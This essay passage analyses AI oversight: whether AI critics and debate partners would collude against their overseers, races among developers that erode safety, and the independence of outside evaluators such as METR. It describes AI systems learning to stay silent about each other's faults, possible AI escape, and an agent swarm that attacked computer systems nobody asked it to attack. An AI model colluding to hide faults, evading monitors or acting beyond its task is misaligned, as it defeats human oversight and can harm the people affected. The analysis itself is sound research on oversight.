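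In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler also considered a worst case in which every system is a superintelligence with dangerous goals and can work out that others like it exist. He argued that such a system would also work out that some of the others are unlike it and have the job of exposing it, so it would see collusion as risky.

He answered that weaker systems could still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to prepare defences with far more physical resources than a later attacker could gather. His case depends largely on whether those defences would hold against a stronger AI, which Yudkowsky doubted.

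A model without memory still retains what it learned in training. If developers reward two models for their joint results, both may learn to stay silent about each other's faults, and that habit would persist in fixed models that never interact more than once. Drexler's restrictions therefore have to apply to training as well as to use. Current training practice often conflicts with these restrictions. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) points out that developers train agents to coordinate on large programming projects, and that the same skills would help the agents collude.

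People may also want agents with lasting goals and memories because such agents are useful. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who generally admires Drexler's work, wrote in *How and why to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler says little about when people would choose such agents. A company that uses an unsafe design can do great harm even if its competitors use safe ones.

Drexler's final argument is that the burden of proof falls on his critics. He wrote that "dismissing promising approaches calls for something like a theorem", since one arrangement that prevents collusion would disprove the claim that advanced AI systems always collude. Describing an arrangement that fails therefore does not refute him. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful because researchers have to decide which approaches are likely to work, and knowing that a good design is possible does little to help them decide. Drexler's argument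 is logically stronger, but Jermyn's is more relevant to the decision that developers face.

### What would settle the dispute

On a middle view, Drexler is right about large, diverse and carefully designed groups, while Yudkowsky is right about pairs. In a proposed method called debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Each needs only one partner to collude, and it can observe that partner throughout a long exchange. Without further constraints, collusion between them may become nearly certain as the systems grow more capable. A large group of different critics with few ways to communicate with each other has much less opportunity to collude.

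People who hold this view would also leave the final check to a simple program where possible. For example, an AI might suggest where to look for the cheapest delivery schedule, while a conventional algorithm proves that no cheaper one exists. Bad suggestions would slow the search without making the answer wrong. But a flood plan involves judgements about costs, risks and people's homes that no program can prove correct.

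To show that collusion is unavoidable, Yudkowsky's side would have to explain how models arrive at a common plan even in the most restricted designs, where they are fixed, have opposed training, make one decision each and have no channel between them. It would also have to explain why greater intelligence makes this more likely. The argument that cleverer systems will think of something is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain how they would collude.

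Drexler's side would need to demonstrate a system in which AI critics keep reporting problems even when silence would benefit them, and continue to make nearly independent mistakes as the models improve. Experiments on AI systems and economic models of collusion among human overseers are relevant, but the basic facts are still uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, would like to fund work on how the systems' similarity, number and communication affect collusion.

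Drexler would also have to show that companies will pay for the safer design. A company can run twenty copies of its best model far more cheaply than it can develop twenty different models, and a competitor that skips the extra critics can release its product sooner.

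## The case that rivalry makes developers less careful

When one company skips safety work to release its product sooner, its competitors can either do the same or fall behind. If they do the same, the first company has a reason to skip even more. People who worry about this process think rivalry between AI developers destroys the caution that Brin and others expect it to enforce.

### A model of the race

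*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, while at 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is high, the skill gaps between teams are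 usually too wide for shortcuts to change the result.

In one example, five teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose all five teams begin with complete precautions, a safety level of 1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, and since a safe win is worth 1, its expected payoff rises by 0.005. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, but it wins only one time in five, so this lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. Every team therefore cuts. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it more often ends in disaster, and the teams stop cutting when safety reaches 0.4,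 where the winner causes a disaster 60% of the time.

With only two teams, each wins half the time, so the same cut loses a team 0.005, as much as it gains, and neither has a reason to start cutting. Teams in a crowded race are more reckless because each will probably lose, and a losing team's shortcuts do it no harm.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, *n* teams with enmity *e* settle at a safety level of µ/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure is higher. The model has other formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With µ at 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

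| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

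Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its own safety until the runner-up would have to take too much risk for overtaking to be worthwhile. The leader cuts more when the two are closer in capability.

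This seems to count against relying on rivals, because they need information about each other to check each other. But the teams in the model learn who is ahead, not who is cutting corners, and can respond only by adjusting their own precautions. Real companies would find it hard to separate these two kinds of information, because testing a competitor's system for faults also shows how capable it is.

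The earlier calculation of the chance that one of several projects lets an AI escape used a fixed 5% risk for each project. If competition makes each project less careful, the risk per project will rise as more projects join the race.

### What the model leaves out

Teams in the model cannot report a reckless rival, sue it or warn its customers, and there is no regulator. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding one and pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety just to make a product work. Because the model describes competition without accountability, its results cannot show that checks between rivals would fail.

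Suppose a regulator fines every team, win or lose, 0.3 for skipping all precautions and proportionately less for skipping some. In the first five-team race, a team that cuts its precautions by 0.01 now loses 0.002 from added risk and 0.003 in fines, which cancels its gain of 0.005. All five teams keep complete precautions. A fine worth less than a third of the prize therefore removes a 60% risk of disaster, if somebody can measure safety accurately and collect the money before a disaster happens. Rivals could help with the measuring, as the downstream paint factory did.

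Customers who value safety would have a similar effect, because precautions would then help a team win. But a business that buys an AI system may care much more about leaks of its own files than about an escape that would harm everyone.

The model also assumes a single race. Real companies release one AI system after another, so they have repeated chances to punish each other's shortcuts. But repeated races can also sustain a truce like the one between the paint factories.

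### Why each developer keeps going

The five teams in the first example gain nothing from their shortcuts. Each still wins one time in five, but its average payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.20 if all five had kept complete precautions. They would all do better to promise not to take shortcuts. But if four keep the promise, the fifth does best by quietly lowering its safety to 0.7, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35% and its average payoff from 0.20 to about 0.245.

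Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes them and adds that each company may think itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. He points to a 2023 open letter that asked all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

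In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, made the argument about itself in *When AI builds itself*, which came from its in-house research institute and was written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Fortune, 2026). They reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. They expected this trend to lead towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Faults too rare to matter much in today's models might then grow from one generation to the next until people lost control.

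Fortune described the essay as urging an industry-wide pause, but the passages that Felstead quotes are more cautious. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the *option* of slowing down, and said that Anthropic expected to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They gave two reasons why one company stopping alone would achieve little:

- It "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that they thought was missing.
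- It might let the least cautious developers catch up, which could leave everyone less safe.

A meaningful pause would need well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

A company that prefers to stop when the others stop has no reason to cheat, and only needs proof that they have stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a harder problem, in which each side, like the fifth team, gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word. Inspections then have to come with penalties. Public statements can't show which problem the AI companies face, because a company that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Penalties also add to the legal difficulty. Felstead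 warns that the same features that would make a pause binding could make it an illegal agreement between competitors under American antitrust law.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 people who work for leading AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They see the pressure at first hand, so their testimony is valuable, but it does not show how much safety work their employers have dropped.

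### Amodei's plan and its limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

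Amodei had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

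1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can report incidents and verify that it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked AI progress can go, with government help where the law stands in the way.
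3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step supplies detection. Without it, no company could know whether the others were keeping to the second.

Amodei sees a limit to the second step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese competitors. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. If the lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, democratic countries cannot gain that much time by themselves.

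To try to lengthen the American lead, Amodei asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry answered that his essay proved an American drive for "technological hegemony", Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

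As Xiang noticed, export controls give the democracies more time for the second step but may make China less willing to take the third. In the race model, they widen the gap between the teams, which lets the leader be more careful, but they may also increase enmity, which makes the leader less careful. The model doesn't settle which effect is larger. Amodei's argument also depends on Chinese developers racing regardless of what American ones do. If they would slow down when American developers did, the budget is larger than he assumes.

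### A race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a successful company can push its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

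This is a plausible way for rivalry to raise standards, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the incentive he describes is to adopt practices that candidates can see. Candidates can find out whether a company publishes its safety research, but will have more trouble judging whether it tested its latest model for long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suggests that candidates who want to impress Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them, giving its competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

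Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. This looks like a bad trade to him because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can get its rivals to improve from second place, which would make the race to the top a weak reason to seek the lead.

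### Whether the argument is too convenient

"We cannot slow down alone" is a useful belief for a company because it lets the company describe its work as dangerous and still continue. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, lists a related claim that if critics discourage the careful developers, the reckless ones will build advanced AI first. Every developer can say this about its rivals, even though they can't all be the careful one.

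The timing of Anthropic's appeals added to the suspicion. Scientific American noted that its June essay came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he did not delay the share sale. Karpf also argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt testing that it already does. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he wants the government to stop it by setting rules that the industry has no part in shaping.

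David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone by some amount, but leaves open how much. It is weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice, because one of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model from theft, which a company would want to do anyway.

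A company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone ought to welcome a law that slows everyone. Amodei's second essay outlines one, with required testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Those limits would go beyond the testing that Karpf says Anthropic already does, and they could hurt the leading company the most. But if every company slows by the same amount, the leader also becomes harder to overtake.

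## The case for outside overseers, and whether they stay independent

A law that limits how fast companies may improve their models works only if someone can check whether each company complies. Competitors have the expertise, but inspecting a company's training methods would reveal its trade secrets to them, and they would gain from accusing it falsely. An outside overseer can study the same secrets without using them to build a rival product, and it has no stake in which company wins.

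Government agencies can oversee AI companies and impose penalties, but they understand the newest models less well than the companies that build them, and rules written in advance soon go out of date. Several proposals therefore have private overseers do the technical work under government supervision.

### A market for oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an early version of such a proposal in 2019. In the latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), they argue that governments have mostly dealt with their lack of expertise by relying on industry bodies to write technical standards. Private experts then end up deciding questions that citizens should settle through politics, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Their scheme divides the work differently:

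1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a matter of principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. The government goes on auditing them afterwards.
3. The law obliges AI companies, and other businesses that use AI, to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
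4. The regulators compete for this business, which gives them a reason to invent better methods. A regulator of banks might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

A private regulator could hold licences from several countries at once, so oversight could cross borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark don't expect this approach to suit every case. Clark works for one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

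*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written before Ball joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary version of outside oversight. A developer that meets the standards of an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. They would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because a legal threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will soon cover ordinary ones built by small firms.

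Ball also points out that antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to exchange safety information directly, and that a private body could pass it between them. Because that body would control the exchange, this would ease the conflict between helping companies coordinate oversight and preventing them from colluding.

American legislators have taken up the idea of outside overseers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates will help a developer in court but won't protect it completely. A Californian bill that offered stronger legal protection failed.

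### Who hires the referee

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, objected to the design of these laws in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers). Developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of 10 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years. If it refuses a certificate, the developer will hire someone else, so an honest refusal costs it 30. If the government rechecks one certificate in five, the penalty for a false one must exceed 150, or fifteen years of profit from that client, to make refusing the better financial choice.

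The threat of losing its licence might be enough to deter a verifier from signing. A verifier with ten clients worth 30 each would lose 300, so a one-in-five chance of losing its licence is an expected loss of 60, twice the 30 it would lose by refusing. But a verifier with only two such clients would lose 60, an expected loss of 12, so it does better by signing. Only a few companies build the most capable AI, so specialised verifiers could easily have that few clients. A government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left too few verifiers.

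More competition between verifiers makes it easier for a developer to leave a strict one. If a public body chose the verifier and paid it from a common fund, refusing a certificate would cost the verifier nothing, and even a small penalty for lying would make honesty the better choice.

AI Frontiers' alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to assess the danger accurately. This works best for moderate harms. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can't lose more than that, even if its client causes $500 billion of damage. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, the expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million. The insurer therefore has far too little reason to worry about the disasters that concern people most, unless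 a government or a large pool of insurers shares the cost.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors hired by the companies they audit comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

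About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where someone inventing a plausible pass would put them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a standard when it did not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring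 more honest people.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator tended to punish the worst offenders. Honest auditing changed the factories' conduct because the regulator read the reports and had the power to close a factory.

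Duflo and her colleagues simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked, so their trial can't show how much each change contributed. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement of the dust in a chimney. Two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which makes a dishonest evaluator harder to catch.

### Credit ratings and bank examiners

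Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business for decades, and lawmakers often called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where the rating agency Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. If the higher ratings had only reflected safer borrowers, they should not have become less accurate.

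Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and disputed this. After accounting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The claim that extra competition makes a paid overseer more lenient is therefore plausible but contested. The Gujarat trial gives much stronger evidence that letting companies choose and pay their overseers is harmful, because researchers randomly assigned factories to the two systems.

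Overseers can also be lenient even when they don't have to win customers. A state agency and a federal agency take turns examining state-chartered American banks, on a schedule set by law. Both use the same rules and rating scale. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and a colleague used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners treated the same bank.

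Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often when their turn came. This leniency was harmful, since banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and his colleagues found that state examiners were lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy, which a strict decision might harm, and to some extent because they had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were bribed or hoped for jobs at banks. A national government that regards its AI companies as vital to the economy, or to competition with China, could likewise be lenient to avoid harming them, without anyone acting corruptly.

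### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who rechecks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | The factory | Rarely anyone |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent engineers |
| Credit rating agencies | The borrower | The borrower | Investors, as defaults occur |
| Examiners of state-chartered banks | A legal rotation | State agencies, largely from bank fees; federal agencies, from their own funds | The next examiner, from the other level of government |
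| Private AI verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The government that licenses them |

The proposals for private AI verifiers resemble Gujarat's old system in letting companies choose and pay their own verifiers, and they rely on government checks to make up for it. A public body could instead pay verifiers from a levy on each large developer, assign them from a licensed pool and repeat some of their tests. Private verifiers would still do the testing. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way by having verifiers report to federal overseers.

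Hadfield, Clark and Ball rely on competition for customers to produce better methods, and assigning verifiers would remove that competition. But a public body could make verifiers compete on accuracy instead, by giving more work to those whose results hold up when repeated. The second-year payments in Gujarat similarly rewarded auditors for accuracy.

The body would need staff who can repeat the tests, and a shortage of such people is one reason to use private verifiers. It would need fewer of them to recheck a sample than to test every model. The example of the bank examiners is also a reason not to give one public agency the final word. If two agencies took turns, each could discover when the other had been too lenient.

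### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The leading AI company Anthropic recently gave unusually deep access to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

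Anthropic gave METR data on how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. The company could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what employees told it.

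Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main published calculation used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

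The published scores alone are consistent with either a large or a slight acceleration. METR's confidence came partly from other evidence, most of which is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

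METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had published a report on its models' risks that acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

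Readers could not tell from the public wording how close the estimate was, though the wording was not false. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A competitor could not have found this discrepancy unless Anthropic had shown it the private report.

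METR had been harsher about an earlier report. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it. METR published its original review alongside a second one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had changed in response to criticism.

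### How independent METR is

Companies that give evaluators access can also stop giving it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no to the question in the title, mainly for four reasons:

- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the government, and a bank can't dismiss them.
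- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Gyges also traces some of its funding, through intermediaries, to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

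Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment. The criticism of the August report is evidence against the suggestion that METR would simply endorse what it was shown. METR also kept its access after the May review, and Anthropic gave it more in August and began giving it "employee-like access" in October. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, which should help with staffing and make it less dependent on free use of models.

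But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk in both reviews, so nobody has yet seen how the company would treat an evaluator that called one of its models too dangerous to use. METR also has to consider future access when it decides how strongly to word a criticism, as an auditor in Gujarat had to consider next year's contract. METR would lose no fees if it lost access, but it could no longer do the work it exists to do.

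Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's requirements for evaluators, who should have expertise in advanced models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators could compare their conclusions, but if Anthropic chooses all of them, a strict one still has reason to fear that the company will replace it, despite the rules about shares and fees.

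Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. In July 2026, British officials learned that Matt Clifford, chair of the government research funding agency ARIA, planned to take a job at Anthropic. They initially agreed that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald 2026). Clifford resigned in September, four days after his new job was announced and two days after a parliamentary committee began asking questions. ARIA does not regulate AI, but governments recruit AI experts from the same small group as AI companies do, and a regulator would face the same problem more often.

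Another parliamentary committee has since tried to recheck METR's work. In November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, who accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's findings (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

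In his reply, Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have good commercial reasons not to publish the material, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition before public safety. Rivalry had given Anthropic a reason to hide the evidence only from other developers. A committee that does not build AI could read it without speeding up any developer's work, provided that nothing leaked.

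METR has seen the evidence, but the only penalty it can impose is publishing its opinion. Byrne's committee has not seen the evidence, though it can question ministers and press for legislation. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give the evidence to people who can change the law, without needing the company's consent.

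## When dividing power disciplines those who hold it

Dividing oversight can leave nobody able to do it, if one body has the evidence and another has the power to act on it. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of a more hopeful case, in which one self-interested official stops another from misusing power. The models show what conditions this requires, but not how often it happens.

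### Two officials and one pool of money

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) treats a constitution as an incomplete contract. It sets out who may decide but cannot specify every decision in advance, so officials have room to serve themselves. Elections discipline officials, but not enough. Dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps if the two have conflicting interests and neither can make policy without the other.

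A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. A public fund holds 100. Officials can take money from it for themselves, but voters set a limit and dismiss anyone who exceeds it. Keeping office is worth 40 to a sole ruler.

The ruler could take the whole pool of 100 and leave office. Staying in office is worth 40 to the ruler, so to prevent this, voters have to set the limit at 60, which makes obeying worth 100 too. A limit of 30 would backfire, because the ruler would get 70 by obeying and 100 by emptying the pool.

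Now suppose two rulers share power, each can draw on the pool freely, and each values office at 20. If voters allow them 30 each, either one does better by grabbing the 70 that the other leaves, because 30 plus the office is worth only 50. The temptation disappears only when each may take 40, because 40 plus the office equals the 60 that the other leaves. Voters then have to tolerate a total of 80, instead of 60 under a sole ruler. With four rulers who each value office at 10, the total rises to 90. It rises because each has less to lose than a sole ruler would but can still take everything the others leave. *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a companion paper by the same three economists, describes this "common pool" problem and warns that badly designed separation can leave voters worse off.

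A better design gives the two officials different jobs. A treasurer decides how much money leaves the pool but can't spend any of it. A minister divides that money between public services and private gain but can't increase the total. Voters keep the treasurer in office only if the total is no more than 50. The treasurer gains nothing by releasing more, because the minister would get the extra money and the treasurer would lose an office worth 20. The minister can take the whole 50 and leave, or take 30 and keep an office worth 20, so voters have to let the minister take 30.

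| Arrangement | Least that voters must let officials take | What remains for the public |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 60 | 40 |
| Two rulers who both draw on the pool | 80 | 20 |
| A treasurer sets the total at 50 and a minister divides it | 30 | 70 |
| The same treasurer and minister, if they can collude | 60 | 40 |

Voters gain by siding with the weaker official. The treasurer never touches the money, so one who wants to stay in office shares the public's interest in a low total. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* adds that divided power helps voters get information. A sole ruler can claim that a road costs 40 when it costs 20 and keep the difference, but a treasurer who also knows the true cost has no reason to support the lie.

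This discipline leaves public services short of money. Only 20 of the 50 units that the treasurer releases reach them, and raising the total would not help, because voters would have to let the minister keep every extra unit. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 2000) later modelled real systems of government and found a similar trade-off. Politicians take more for themselves in a parliamentary system than in a presidential one, where power is more divided, but the parliamentary system comes closer to supplying the public services that people need.

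### How a secret deal undoes the design

If the treasurer and the minister both behave, they get 70 between them, made up of the minister's 30 and two offices worth 20 each. If they collude, the treasurer can release all 100 for them to share, which leaves them 30 better off even though they lose their offices. Voters could remove the temptation by letting them take 60, but a sole ruler would have taken the same amount. Persson and colleagues therefore argue that the rules for appointing the two bodies have to be designed to prevent collusion. To the same end, Madison wanted each department to have little say in choosing the members of the others.

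Once the treasurer has released the money, the minister can keep all of it, so the treasurer will agree to the deal only if something makes the minister's promise to share it believable, such as a long friendship or a secret that each could reveal about the other.

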